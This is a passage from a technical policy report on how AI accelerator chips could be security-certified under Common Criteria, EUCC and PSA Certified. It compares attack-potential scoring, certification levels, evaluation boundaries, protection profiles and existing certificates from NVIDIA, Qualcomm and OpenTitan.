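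A laboratory can save time by asking for special test samples, such as chips that run any test program or contain a known key. It then works out the score with and without those samples and normally uses the lower result. ENISA adds as many as nine points for the samples, depending on how well the maker guards them, because a real attacker would have to steal or buy them.

Parts of the table fit an expensive AI chip badly. ENISA tells evaluators to consider what samples cost, but the points in the table depend only on the number of samples. Nine example accelerators cost $270,000 in total but add no points, whereas a single tool at that price would count as bespoke and add five or six.

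Software attacks are a bigger problem. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs an industry group on attack methods, argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that laboratories apply the smartcard table to products it wasn't designed for. Smartcards run simple software and often share keys, so the table concentrates on physical attacks. Connected chips usually have individual keys, and remote attacks on them are a much greater concern. O'Donoghue also objects that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts, such as one on a Qualcomm secure environment that combined four separate flaws.

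Suppose an expert spends several months developing a program that steals data from other customers on a rented accelerator, using public information and an ordinary computer. Identification scores 11 points. If anyone can then run the finished program within an hour, exploitation scores 2, and the total of 13 is too low for any rating. The low score is defensible because such a program could spread quickly. But the score would be the same whether the program had to get past one barrier or four, so the maker gets little credit for the other three.

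New standards may eventually help. CCUF (2026), the Common Criteria users' forum, reports that ISO is working on how to evaluate AI functions and score attacks on deep-learning technology. These projects appear to be more about AI models than the chips that run them.

### Review, publication and the EUCC levels

When the laboratory finishes, it writes an evaluation technical report. The certification body checks that the evidence supports the report and that the laboratory followed the methodology. The body can ask for corrections or more work before issuing a certificate.

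The technical report stays confidential, but the public gets the certificate, a shorter certification report and the Security Target. The European Commission's 2025 amendment requires ENISA to publish the Security Target for every EUCC certificate. A buyer should read the Security Target first because it contains the boundary and the assumptions.

EUCC certificates have one of two assurance levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis and not on the EAL:

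- "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2.
- "High" covers AVA_VAN levels 3, 4 and 5.

The example accelerator with the 24-point attack could therefore get a "high" certificate, even though it resists only attackers with enhanced-basic potential. A chip whose easiest attack scored 31 would also be certified "high". If the maker puts the EUCC label on its chip, the label must also show the AVA_VAN level, and a buyer should rely on that number.

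The European Commission allows levels 4 and 5 mainly in two technical domains where laboratories have agreed methods: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware protected by a physical enclosure. A separate root of trust could probably qualify as a device similar to a smartcard. A whole accelerator is more doubtful, because most of its circuits do arithmetic and its software is far more complex. Outside those domains, the maker would need a suitable profile on an EU list or approval from the national authority as an exceptional case. The profiles now on that list are for electronic signatures, so they would not help. Level 3 has no such restriction, so it is the more realistic target for a whole accelerator.

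### Where other countries recognise the certificate

More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept one another's certificates up to a limit. According to the plan behind the current rules, quoted in atsec (2012), countries that have no jointly developed profile for a type of product recognise its evaluation only up to EAL2, plus the maker's procedures for fixing flaws. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of older lecture slides, gives a higher limit of EAL4, so recognition has narrowed.

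Countries in the worldwide arrangement recognise the Rambus certificate only for components up to EAL2, while members of an older European agreement recognise components up to EAL7. A government outside Europe may therefore ignore the AVA_VAN.5 result, which is the most valuable part. A private buyer can still read the report and decide how much weight to give the tests.

EUCC is replacing the European agreement. An EUCC certificate is valid throughout the EU, but recognition elsewhere will depend on new agreements between the EU and other countries. EU members can keep their existing arrangements for a limited time.

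### How long it takes and what it costs

The testing laboratory jtsec gives an undated average timetable of 27 working weeks for EAL4.

| Work | Who does it | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Security Target and other documents | Consultant | 1–9 |
| Document checks, testing and vulnerability analysis | Laboratory | 3–19 |
| Review | Certification body | 20–27 |

Vulnerability analysis is the laboratory's longest task, at seven weeks, and higher AVA_VAN levels take more work. ENISA expects level 5 testing of a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months after the evaluators finish their analysis on paper.

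Other estimates vary widely. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+* advertises evaluations that finish in four months, but CCLab is a laboratory that sells evaluations. The UT Austin slides give four to six months and $100,000–170,000 for EAL2, and one to two years and $300,000–750,000 for EAL4. Those US prices are old, and NIAP no longer uses EALs. Patel recently wrote that evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which suggests that the general scale has not changed much.

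At $750,000, an EAL4 evaluation would add only $15 to the cost of each of the example accelerators made in one year, although that figure probably leaves out much of the engineers' time and any design changes. Delay is a greater problem than cost for an expensive chip, as it is with an outside assessment under the CRA. A two-year evaluation that begins after launch may not finish until customers are already buying the next generation. According to an estimate in a presentation published by ENISA, an evaluation run alongside development adds only about a month to the schedule. That fits jtsec's timetable if the laboratory can begin while engineers are still developing the chip, although the final tests need a finished one.

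### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Patel evaluated network and server products at a US laboratory from 2019 to 2021, and he sorts the failures he knows of into nine classes. His evidence is limited to his experience at that one laboratory, supplemented with published documents, and he doesn't estimate how common any failure is. His account is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which failures are most likely on an AI chip.

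| Failure | How it shows itself | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdrawn boundary | The maker has to redraw the boundary and rewrite documents and test plans | Including only parts for which somebody can supply evidence |
| Unsuitable profile | The product lacks a mandatory feature | Comparing the product with the exact profile before committing |
| False claims | The maker lists twelve encryption options but tests find nine | Running the laboratory's published tests beforehand |
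| Poor evidence | Documents go back and forth, or nobody can show why a test passed | Writing documents from the finished design and planning how to record tests |
| Inherited cryptography | Work stops while the maker waits for suppliers | Listing every algorithm early and starting with the random number generator |
| Uneven testing | Functions that are hard to test get less attention | Building in ways to trigger and observe failures |
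| Limited vulnerability analysis | Somebody finds a serious flaw after certification | Giving the laboratory a full list of components and buying extra attack tests |
| Unusable instructions | Evaluators cannot reach the certified configuration | Having a newcomer set up a fresh device from the draft |
| Changes after certification | Updates or new settings take the product outside its certificate | Designing updates that leave evaluated functions alone |

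Patel argues that a maker can prevent most of these failures cheaply. Comparing a product with a profile, for example, might take an engineer a week. This is his professional judgement, not a measured result. A mistake costs much more in a chip than in the network equipment he tested, because a router maker can often add a missing function in a firmware release, while the maker of the example accelerator may need new silicon.

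A maker that wants to advertise as much certified hardware as possible can draw the evaluation boundary too widely. If the example accelerator's boundary included memory bought from another company, the laboratory could ask for design documents that that company refuses to release. Patel cites two published Security Targets whose revision histories record boundary problems. In one, the maker expanded the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. In the other, the maker removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one.

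A boundary that is too narrow, such as one around the root of trust alone, is tempting because it causes less trouble during the evaluation. Patel's remedy for a boundary that is too wide is to name the person who will supply the design evidence and test access for each part inside it. This does not prevent a boundary from being too narrow, so the maker also needs to ask which functions its customers rely on.

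A composite evaluation can let the supplier of a root-of-trust chiplet keep its design secret from the accelerator's maker. The supplier gets its own certificate for the chiplet, and the laboratory that evaluated it shares the relevant results with the laboratory evaluating the accelerator. This works only if the supplier already has a certificate or agrees to get one.

Chip makers often have to state exactly what encryption designed by another company does. NIAP requires a NIST certificate for every algorithm that NIST can test, and the certificate has to match the product. A supplier's certificate might cover AES with 128-bit keys when the accelerator uses 256-bit keys, or it might apply to a different processor. The laboratory cannot fix a mismatch by running more tests itself, so the evaluation stops until someone gets the right certificate.

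The maker may also have to prove that the chip destroys keys it no longer needs. That can be difficult with flash memory, which spreads data over different cells to reduce wear. The software may report that it has erased a key while an old copy remains in another cell.

**Entropy.** Entropy is unpredictability, and a chip needs it to generate keys that nobody can guess. The raw material comes from physical noise in the circuits. Evaluators measure it as min-entropy, which depends on the probability of the most likely result:

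min-entropy per bit = −log₂(probability of the most likely value)

A perfect source produces 0 and 1 equally often and gives 1 bit of min-entropy per raw bit. A flawed source that produces 1 in 60% of cases gives only −log₂(0.6), or about 0.74 bits. If the raw bits are independent, 256 of them contain about 189 bits of min-entropy, so the chip would need to combine at least 348 raw bits to make a full-strength 256-bit key.

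To check this, the evaluators need to know where the noise comes from, how the chip detects a failing source and what the raw output looks like. Patel describes three obstacles. The source may be inside a licensed block whose supplier won't document it, the product may have no supported way to release the raw output, and the evaluators may need more of that output than the device can store. He recalls using scripts to move the data off a device in pieces.

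The maker of the example accelerator could face all three, because it buys its root of trust from a supplier. It should require the documents and the raw output in the purchase contract, and include a way to read the output before the design is final. It also has to keep attackers from using that access on the chips it sells. If only special test chips have that access, ENISA's method treats them as open samples, and the maker has to guard them.

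Failure tests raise a similar problem. To check that the accelerator shuts down when its noise source degrades, the laboratory has to degrade the source, which may be impossible from outside the chip. The maker can supply a version with a test switch, but the laboratory is then testing a slightly different product from the one customers will buy.

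## Taking a chip through PSA Certified

PSA Certified is a lighter alternative to Common Criteria for chips in connected devices such as cameras, door locks and smart plugs. The maker chooses one of four certification levels, and a laboratory tests only the chip's root of trust, usually for a fixed number of days. Some of these small chips run AI models, but the scheme does not evaluate the circuits that run them.

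### From Arm to GlobalPlatform

Arm, which designs the processor cores in many small devices, launched PSA Certified in 2019 with six partners: four testing laboratories, the security-software company Prove & Run and the certification body TrustCB. PSA stands for Platform Security Architecture, an Arm specification.

This arrangement created two conflicts of interest. The laboratories helped write the rules for tests that chip makers would pay them to run, and Arm owned a scheme that certified chips built on its own designs. The Level 4 rules from PSA Certified (2024) list Arm and eleven partners, most of them laboratories, as authors and name Arm as the copyright owner.

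In 2025 Arm gave the scheme to GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. Rob Coombs of Arm, who co-founded the scheme, wrote that the move would ensure its neutrality. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Governance* (2025) dates the transfer to August, although the announcement came in September.

Under the new rules, a certification body must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for such bodies, and have more than three years' experience checking the scheme's Level 1 questionnaires. The experience requirement favours bodies that already worked for the scheme under Arm. Each year, a certification body must report which products it certified and which certificates it withdrew. It should also let other certification bodies review its work.

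The transfer does more to address Arm's conflict of interest than the laboratories', because every laboratory must be a GlobalPlatform member and take part in the working groups that maintain the rules. Arm also had influence at GlobalPlatform before the transfer, since Coombs signed *PSA Certified now available with GlobalPlatform's SESIP evaluation methodology* as GlobalPlatform's vice chair. In June 2026, GlobalPlatform (2026) announced that it would also take over the scheme's programming interfaces, the standard commands through which software uses a chip's security functions.

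### What the root of trust must do

A chip in the scheme has a secure side and an ordinary side, and its hardware keeps them apart. The root of trust is on the secure side. It includes start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture, as well as firmware that the maker can update. GlobalPlatform's *SESIP Profile for PSA Certified™ Level 2* (2025) requires 13 functions, which fall into five groups:

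- identifying the chip and attesting to its identity and state
- starting only genuine firmware, and refusing older versions that break the maker's rules
- installing updates securely
- keeping out programs on the ordinary side and less trusted programs on the secure side
- encrypting data, generating random numbers and keys, and storing secrets

The operating system and applications on the ordinary side are outside the evaluation. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified™ Attack Methods* (2025) tells laboratories to assume that an attacker can already run code there, because that software is too large and complex to be free of flaws. This assumption makes the evaluation a demanding test of the root of trust, but a certificate is no evidence that the ordinary side is secure.

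### The four levels

Laboratories score attacks using the same points system that European evaluators use for smartcards, except that they give no points for special test samples. A chip fails if any attack succeeds with a score in the range for the chip's level.

| Level | Attacks considered | Laboratory effort | Scores the chip must resist | Nearest AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None tested | Check of a questionnaire | – | None stated |
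| 2 | Software attacks that spread easily | 25 person-days | 0–15 | 2 |
| 3 | Software and physical attacks | 35 person-days | 0–20 | 3 |
| 4 | Stronger software and physical attacks | No guideline | 0–24 | 4 |

The day counts are the scheme owners' planned workloads for a standard chip, not the time real evaluations took.

For Level 1, the maker answers a questionnaire about its chip. A laboratory assesses the answers, and a certification body reviews the assessment. A chip without secure boot should not pass, but nobody attacks the chip to find out whether its secure boot works. Makers of operating systems and finished devices can also get Level 1 certificates.

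For Level 2, the maker supplies the chip, its user instructions, a Security Target and the source code of the root of trust, but not the hardware design. The laboratory reviews the code, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. According to PSA Certified, the 25 days also include writing the report. GlobalPlatform's estimate is for an evaluation that covers only one cryptographic algorithm, so a maker that wants more checked should expect to pay for more time. The Level 2 profile gives the AVA_VAN level as 2 in its text but 3 in a table, and the 15-point limit fits AVA_VAN level 2.

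A maker can also submit a prototype built on an FPGA before it has a finished chip. If the prototype passes, the maker gets a "Level 2 Ready" logo but no certificate.

At Level 2, a physical attack counts only if doing it once lets the attacker attack other devices without repeating it. Suppose an attacker uses a brief voltage dip to get past a signature check, then finds a secret key that every unit of the chip shares. GlobalPlatform gives the attack 11 points for the expert work of developing it. Attacking another unit adds only 2 points, because anyone can now load malicious firmware onto it.

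11 + 2 = 13 points

The chip fails Level 2. Without a shared key, the attacker has to repeat the voltage dip on every target, which takes some skill and specialised equipment.

11 + 9 = 20 points

That attack does not count at Level 2, but a chip that is vulnerable to it fails Level 3.

At Level 3, the laboratory also searches academic papers for relevant attacks, and the certification body approves its test plan, according to PSA Certified. PSA Certified's Level 3 profile (2024) still does not require the maker to supply the hardware design. Ten extra days is not much time for this work, since GlobalPlatform estimates that an expert needs more than a week to develop the voltage attack alone. A laboratory that can't finish an attack in time can estimate the score from partial tests, provided it explains its reasoning.

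At Level 4, the laboratory must also consider attacks that use lasers to disturb the circuits. GlobalPlatform's example gives 23 points to an attack that needs two well-timed voltage dips, although GlobalPlatform's own scale would give 21 for the times stated in the example. Either score is too high for the attack to count against a chip at Level 3, but low enough to fail the chip at Level 4.

Level 4 certificates cover a component of the root of trust and come in two types. The "iSE/SE" type, for an integrated secure enclave or a separate secure element, must cover start-up, updates, encryption, random numbers, key storage and resistance to physical attack. The "RoT Component" type can cover much less, requiring only identification, resistance to physical attack, updates where possible and at least one further function.

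PSA Certified gives no time guideline for Level 4 because the components vary so much. It also leaves out two requirements that normally accompany AVA_VAN.4 in Common Criteria: a description of the security architecture and tests based on the product's design. The laboratory therefore has less evidence to work from, although it considers an attacker of the same strength.

### Reusing a certificate in a larger product

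Like Common Criteria, PSA Certified allows composite evaluations. Suppose the maker of a $2 camera chip buys a secure enclave with a Level 4 iSE/SE certificate (SE stands for secure element). The laboratory can rely on that certificate instead of attacking the enclave again. It tests the rest of the chip at Level 3 and checks that nobody can tap the connection between the enclave and the rest of the chip. The chip can then get a "Level 3+SE" certificate, which the company that builds the camera can cite in turn.

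An enclave with SESIP level 4 or a Common Criteria evaluation at AVA_VAN.4 would also qualify. "Level 2+SE" combines a Level 2 chip with an enclave that has at least a Level 3 component certificate, SESIP level 3 or AVA_VAN.3. In such a chip, only the functions inside the enclave have passed tests against physical attack. A key loses that protection if the chip copies it out of the enclave.

PSA Certified warns that a function that passes in a component does not automatically pass in the larger product. For example, an enclave might check its own firmware at start-up while the chip around it starts unchecked firmware. The chip's designers might also fail to use the isolation the enclave provides.

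Most PSA Certified evaluations now follow SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, though PSA Certified also has an older method of its own. SESIP is GlobalPlatform's simplified version of the Common Criteria method. It became the European standard EN 17927 in 2023, and the bodies drafting standards for the CRA may draw on it. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 17927:2023* (2023), it includes a method for reusing results and combining certified parts.

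A chip can have a SESIP certificate without being PSA Certified. SESIP requires only two functions of every product, identification and secure updates, and the maker chooses the others. PSA Certified adds its fixed list of functions, which makes it easier for a buyer to compare two chips.

### The first Level 4 certificates

Silicon Labs, which makes low-power wireless chips, received the first Level 4 certificate on 31 July 2025 after testing by Keysight Riscure. PSA Certified's *Series 3 Secure Vault™ Certificates* (2025) lists the product as Secure Vault, the security subsystem in a family of chips for lights, plugs and switches, and the type as "RoT Component". But Flaherty's *World's first SoC with PSA Level 4 security* reported the type as iSE/SE and described the whole chip as certified.

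A RoT Component certificate may cover only a few functions, and it does not by itself qualify a chip for Level 3+SE. A certificate for the security subsystem does not show that the main processor or the radio resists a Level 4 attack.

Infineon's certificate followed on 8 November, with SGS Brightsight as the laboratory. PSA Certified's *Infineon Edge Protect Secure Enclave Certificates* (2025) lists the type as iSE/SE and only the enclave as the product. The enclave stores keys, checks firmware at start-up, detects tampering and has defences against side-channel and fault-injection attacks.

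The total number of PSA certificates would be a poor measure of how many chips have passed laboratory attack tests, because it also counts Level 1 questionnaires, operating systems and finished devices. The certification bodies' yearly reports should make it easier to count the chips at Level 2 and above.

### Whether a certificate covers the AI part

Infineon's PSOC Edge microcontrollers, which include small neural processors, probably contain the certified enclave. The certificate's description does not mention a neural processor because none of the scheme's 13 required functions involves running a model.

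A laboratory may still examine the neural processor as a way into the secure side. In one of GlobalPlatform's example attacks, a malicious program reads secrets it cannot reach itself by using a peripheral that has direct access to memory and that the maker has configured badly. The attack scores only 7 points, so a chip vulnerable to it would fail at Level 2 or above. A neural processor that reads its model directly from memory could create the same weakness.

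The model gets less protection. If a camera maker stores a face-recognition model in the chip's encrypted storage, somebody who removes the memory chip should not be able to read the model. But if the neural processor runs on the ordinary side, the model has to be readable there while in use, and the evaluation assumes that an attacker can already run code on that side. A camera maker that wants to keep its model secret therefore needs evidence beyond the PSA certificate.

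### Compared with Common Criteria

The main argument for PSA Certified is cost. The scheme's owners give evaluation times in days but no prices, so suppose a laboratory charges $2,000 a day. A 35-day Level 3 evaluation would then cost $70,000, or 1.4 cents per chip over 5 million microcontrollers. An EAL4 evaluation at $750,000, the top of the old US estimates, would add 15 cents per chip. The Infineon executive's estimate is that buyers of a $3 device will accept at most 15 cents for all of its security. The comparison is rough, because the $70,000 leaves out the certification body's fee and any changes to the design.

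Without a cheap scheme, many of these chips would probably get no independent test. Even a short evaluation has a good chance of finding crude mistakes, such as the badly configured peripheral. Those mistakes matter most in cheap devices because one attacker can exploit them in millions of units.

The case against PSA Certified is that its evaluators see less of how a chip is made and have less time than Common Criteria evaluators. They do not need the hardware design at Levels 2 and 3, whereas Common Criteria evaluators see the source code or circuit design from EAL4 upwards. The Level 2 profile also does not require anyone to inspect the maker's development site. If a chip's worst flaw would take the laboratory 40 days to find, the chip can pass because the evaluation ends sooner. GlobalPlatform itself requires more of secure elements. Its Common Criteria profile for them, which Spain's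 Centro Criptológico Nacional certified, requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and stricter security at the development site.

For a $2 chip in a smart plug, the saving is probably worth the loss of depth. The argument is weaker for a chip that protects something worth months of an attacker's time, such as a data-centre accelerator running a $200 million model.

PSA Certified also has less standing in law. A certificate does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the CRA, and it cannot replace the NIAP evaluation that US national security systems require. GlobalPlatform's certificate template has an optional field for whether the product passed the CRA section of the questionnaire. That may help a maker organise its technical documentation, but the authorities do not have to accept it. A Level 3 certificate could even make compliance harder. It certifies that a microcontroller resists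 physical attack at AVA_VAN.3, so the maker would struggle to argue that the chip belongs in CRA Class I rather than Class II.

Chip makers choose and pay the laboratory under both EUCC and PSA Certified. A national authority supervises the laboratories under EUCC, while private certification bodies do so under PSA Certified. GlobalPlatform, whose members include those laboratories and certification bodies, can suspend a PSA Certified laboratory's licence. Accreditation and the yearly reports provide some outside scrutiny of PSA Certified, but the reports go to the scheme's own community and have to describe the flaw behind a withdrawn certificate only if the flaw is already public.

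## Deciding what to certify on an AI chip

PSA Certified fixes which part of a chip the laboratory tests. Under Common Criteria, the maker of the example accelerator has to choose where to draw the boundary around the tested part. With a small boundary, certification costs less and the certificate stays accurate for longer, because fewer of the parts inside change. A large boundary covers more of the attacks customers worry about, but somebody has to supply evidence for every part inside it.

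### Three boundaries for the example accelerator

The maker could certify the root of trust alone, the whole chip with its firmware and encrypted memory, or a server with eight accelerators and the links between them. The table assumes an EAL4 evaluation.

| Boundary | Evidence needed | Threats covered | What the certificate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Its circuit design and firmware, its source of random numbers, and how the factory loads keys | Stealing the chip's unique key, starting altered firmware, forging attestation | Memory encryption, separation of customers, most of the firmware |
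| Chip with firmware and encrypted memory | The same, plus the rest of the security firmware, the memory encryption and the circuits that separate customers | Also reading or changing data in memory, and one customer attacking another on the same chip | The host processor, links to other chips, server management |
| Whole server | The same for every accelerator, plus evidence from the makers of the host processor, network cards and management controller | Also tapping the links, and taking over the server through its management controller | The cloud company's software, customers' models, and other servers |

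Suppose a customer who rents part of an accelerator reads another customer's model from the accelerator's memory. A certificate for the root of trust would still be correct, because the attack never touched the key, but it would not help the customer whose model was stolen. If a technician copied the model by tapping the link between two accelerators, even a certificate for the whole chip would not cover the attack.

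The accelerator's maker couldn't easily apply for a certificate covering the whole server, though that boundary sounds best for customers. The maker sells chips, and other companies build the servers and choose the remaining parts. The server builder would have to apply, and it would need design documents from half a dozen suppliers.

### The profiles that come closest

A chip maker could certify the root of trust against the *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) from DSC-iTC, an international group that includes Google, Samsung and NIAP. The profile describes security hardware that sits inside a larger product and stores keys, uses them on request and destroys them afterwards. A maker can evaluate the component once and reuse the evidence for every device that contains an identical one. Version 2.1, from November 2025, added post-quantum cryptography.

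The profile requires the component to resist physical attack and to stay secure during fault injection. However, it sets the vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN level 1, so the laboratory has to consider only attackers with basic potential. A thief who wants a $200 million model is likely to be much more capable. Attestation is also optional, so a buyer who wants it has to check that the Security Target includes it.

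PP-0117, the profile for secure subsystems inside larger chips, is much more demanding. Eurosmart, a European association of digital security companies, wrote it for a subsystem isolated from the rest of the chip. Germany's cybersecurity authority, BSI, certified the current version in December 2023. BSI's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC), Version 1.8* (2023) lists the required assurance as EAL4 with AVA_VAN level 5, plus stricter requirements for testing, fixing flaws and protecting the development site.

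Menda-Shabat (2023), in *Secure Sub-System in System on Chip (SoC) Protection Profile*, calls the earlier lack of such a profile "a major adoption barrier" for security functions inside larger chips. Makers could use an existing profile for security chips, such as those in smartcards, but it suited these built-in functions less well. Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* lists support for memory outside the subsystem as one of the main differences from that profile. Eurosmart (2024) later added a package of requirements for secure updates. The root of trust in an accelerator would probably need both.

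A builder can have a whole server evaluated against NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026). Version 2.0, from April, lists GPUs among a platform's typical components, so the evaluation would include the accelerators and their firmware. NIAP offers two sets of requirements for servers, one that relies on the data centre for physical protection and one that requires protection in the server itself. If the server contains a security component that has already passed an evaluation under the DSC-iTC profile, the builder can leave that component out of the server's evaluation.

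NIAP's profile suits a rented AI server badly. It excludes direct attacks by one tenant on another, although it covers a tenant who learns another's secrets from the physical effects of the computer's operation. NIAP also assumes that administrators are trustworthy, whereas customers pay for encrypted memory and attestation largely to avoid trusting the cloud company's administrators. None of the profile's nine threats specifically concerns traffic between accelerators, though the threat of physical probing could include a tapped link.

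None of these profiles is specific to AI accelerators, and neither NIAP's list nor the EU's list of recommended profiles includes one that is. Another national scheme or an industry group could have one. These profiles fit the whole-chip boundary worst, because the DSC-iTC profile and PP-0117 cover too little of the chip and NIAP's platform profile covers a complete computer. To certify the whole chip, the maker would have to write its own Security Target without a profile, which EUCC allows and NIAP does not.

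### What other companies have had tested

**NVIDIA DRIVE OS.** NVIDIA has a Common Criteria certificate for a hypervisor that runs on Orin, its chip for cars, but the certificate does not cover the chip. A hypervisor divides one computer into separate virtual machines, which could, for example, keep a hacked entertainment system away from the software that helps drive the car. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) gives the result as EAL4 with a basic process for fixing flaws. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists the vulnerability analysis as AVA_VAN level 3 and the certificate as valid from 19 February 2026 to 19 February 2031.

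In the Security Target, NVIDIA (2025) places the Orin chip, the firmware that starts it and the software in its secure area outside the certification boundary. It assumes that all three work correctly and that the hardware is physically secure and resists tampering. The certificate covers the hypervisor's decision about which memory the GPU may use, but not the circuit that stops the GPU from reading anything else.

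According to Brown, the laboratory repeated all of NVIDIA's own tests and added a few more. It also spent three weeks on penetration tests and found no exploitable vulnerability. These tests were all software attacks, which makes sense for a product with no hardware inside its boundary.

Brown's report also appears to contain an editing mistake. It states that the product's own security functions counter every threat the evaluation revealed. The next sentence, apparently left over from a template, is an instruction to keep that statement only if no assumptions about the product's environment help counter threats. NVIDIA's Security Target relies on several such assumptions, so the statement should probably have been deleted. A buyer who read only the certification report could easily conclude that the software needs no help from the chip.

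In 2019, BSI certified a security subsystem inside Qualcomm's SDM855 mobile processor at EAL4 with AVA_VAN level 5, which is comparable to a smartcard's certification. eeNews Europe's *SoC security element receives ISO/IEC 15408 security certificate* reported that it was the first security element inside a mobile processor to achieve this certification. BSI renewed the certificate four years later, reusing some of the earlier results (BSI, 2023).

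The boundary contains the subsystem's circuits, operating system, cryptographic software and the special packaging around the chip. It also covers the subsystem's defences against physical attack and its control over memory that it shares with the rest of the phone chip. The main processor, graphics processor and modem are outside the boundary. Qualcomm's certificate is the best evidence that a maker can get a very strict certificate for a small part of a large, complicated chip. Qualcomm used the older profile for security chips, so a maker does not always have to wait for one that fits perfectly.

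OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust. Its first chip is already in Chromebooks, and Google also plans to use it in its data centres. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested the chip with Google and lowRISC, which maintains the design, and reported the tests in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*.

The researchers assumed a very strong attacker with physical access. They opened chips with chemicals and precision milling, measured side channels, and disturbed the circuits with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. They tested the main core, the memory and the cryptographic circuits separately. Other laboratories can repeat the work because the design and the catalogue of tests are public.

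The OpenTitan evaluation did not lead to a Common Criteria certificate. The laboratory site is certified at EAL7, but that certification does not extend to the chips tested there. Fraunhofer AISEC's account also gives no attack scores, so a buyer cannot translate the result into an AVA_VAN level. But the tests covered physical attacks on finished silicon, which the DRIVE OS evaluation did not, so OpenTitan's uncertified result is more relevant than NVIDIA's certificate to a buyer worried about fault injection.

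### Where Common Criteria fits AI chips badly

#### New designs every year

The revision history in NVIDIA's Security Target begins in August 2024, 18 months before the certificate. In that time NVIDIA changed the scope once and moved to a different version of the product. Suppose the maker of the example accelerator replaces its design every year, and an 18-month evaluation begins nine months before launch. The certificate would arrive nine months after launch, in time to influence only the last 12,500 of the 50,000 sales. It would still help customers who already had the chip, if they ran the certified firmware.

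Patel describes the certified build of software that changes every week as "archaeology", because it is out of date by the time the certificate appears. An accelerator partly shares this problem because its firmware changes, although its circuits stay fixed.

#### Attackers with physical access

Designs for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, normally treat physical attacks as out of scope. CNAS warned in 2024 that the H100's version could not stop attackers with physical access, such as dishonest staff at AI companies and data centres, or foreign governments and companies with smuggled chips. The *TEE.fail* attack on server processors and NVIDIA's attestation check has since shown that such attacks can be cheap.

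A maker can leave such attacks out of a Common Criteria evaluation by adding an assumption, as NVIDIA did for DRIVE OS. But the certificate is then of little use to an AI developer that does not trust the data centre's staff.

The alternative is to make the hardware harder to attack. CNAS suggests stronger defences against side channels and an enclosure that resists or detects tampering. It argues that the enclosure need not be perfect, as long as opening it is expensive or risks destroying the chip. An enclosure might also help with certification, because hardware in a protective box is one of the two technical domains in which EUCC normally allows AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5. But the box would have to let out a great deal of heat and still allow technicians to replace failed parts.

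#### Many chips that work as one

A large model runs on many accelerators at once, and they constantly exchange parts of the model and the customer's data. A server with eight accelerators, each linked directly to every other, would have 28 links. Each link needs encryption, and the chips at its two ends need to verify each other. A certificate for one chip might cover the encryption circuit, but not whether the server uses it correctly on all 28 links.

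A group of chips is also only as secure as its weakest member. If an attacker steals the attestation key of a single accelerator, a fake chip can join the group and receive its share of the model. Certifying the whole cluster isn't practical under the current method, because it applies to a fixed configuration and a cloud company with thousands of accelerators may replace some every day. In 2024 CNAS listed extending confidential computing from single chips to whole clusters as a promising research direction.

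#### Components that learn

Common Criteria requirements are usually lists that an evaluator can check, such as the permitted algorithms and key sizes. Patel points out that a machine-learning component does not fit this method. Nobody can list everything it will do, its behaviour changes whenever its weights change, and people discover its typical failures only by experiment.

This is a serious problem for an AI product but a smaller one for an AI chip, because the accelerator does arithmetic and the customer's model is outside all three boundaries. A requirement such as "one customer cannot read another's memory" is just as testable whether the memory holds a language model or a spreadsheet. The problem would affect the chip if the maker used a learned component for security, such as a small neural network that monitors the supply voltage for signs of fault injection. It might catch 99%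 of the laboratory's attempts, but nobody could list in advance which attacks it would miss.

### Whether a small, stable core is enough

Makers could address most of these difficulties by certifying only a small part that rarely changes, the root of trust. If the root of trust is sound, it can check each new version of everything else. The DSC-iTC profile supports this approach by letting a maker reuse the evidence, and Qualcomm's certificate shows that a small core can pass very strict tests. The evaluation could also begin long before the rest of the chip is ready.

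Patel mentions certifying "a smaller, stabler core" as a possible answer for fast-changing software, but he thinks nobody has yet made this work within a certification scheme. The approach is more promising for hardware, because a root of trust has a clear physical boundary and few functions. Whether certifying only the core is enough for the example accelerator depends on how stable that core is and where attackers strike.

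The core may not stay the same from one generation of chips to the next. DSC-iTC updated its profile in October 2024 and again in November 2025, the second time partly to add post-quantum algorithms. A maker that adds those algorithms to its root of trust has changed the component. Even an unchanged design can leak different signals when it is made with a new manufacturing process or sits next to different circuits. Qualcomm's certificate is for the subsystem in one named phone chip. The 2023 renewal was for the same chip, with what BSI's web page describes as additional cryptographic functions. The renewal shows that a maker can reuse results over time, but not that it can carry a certificate over to the next generation of chips.

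Recent attacks are a bigger problem for the argument. A strict evaluation of the root of trust might have found the weakness that let the software attack extract a root secret from an AMD server processor. But *GPUBreach* took over a computer by flipping bits in a graphics card's memory, and *TEE.fail* exploited repetition in Intel's encrypted memory. A certificate for the root of trust alone would have covered neither the graphics memory nor the memory encryption. A sound root of trust can confirm that a chip is running the maker's genuine firmware, but not that the firmware isolates customers from one another.

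A certified core is therefore a good first step but not enough for customers who want to protect a model. For the example accelerator, a sensible plan would have two parts:

- The supplier certifies the root of trust at AVA_VAN level 5. PP-0117 fits if the root of trust is a block inside the main chip, while the older profile for security chips may be better for a separate chiplet.
- The maker then has a composite evaluation of the whole chip at AVA_VAN level 3, using its own Security Target. The boundary includes the memory encryption and the separation of customers.

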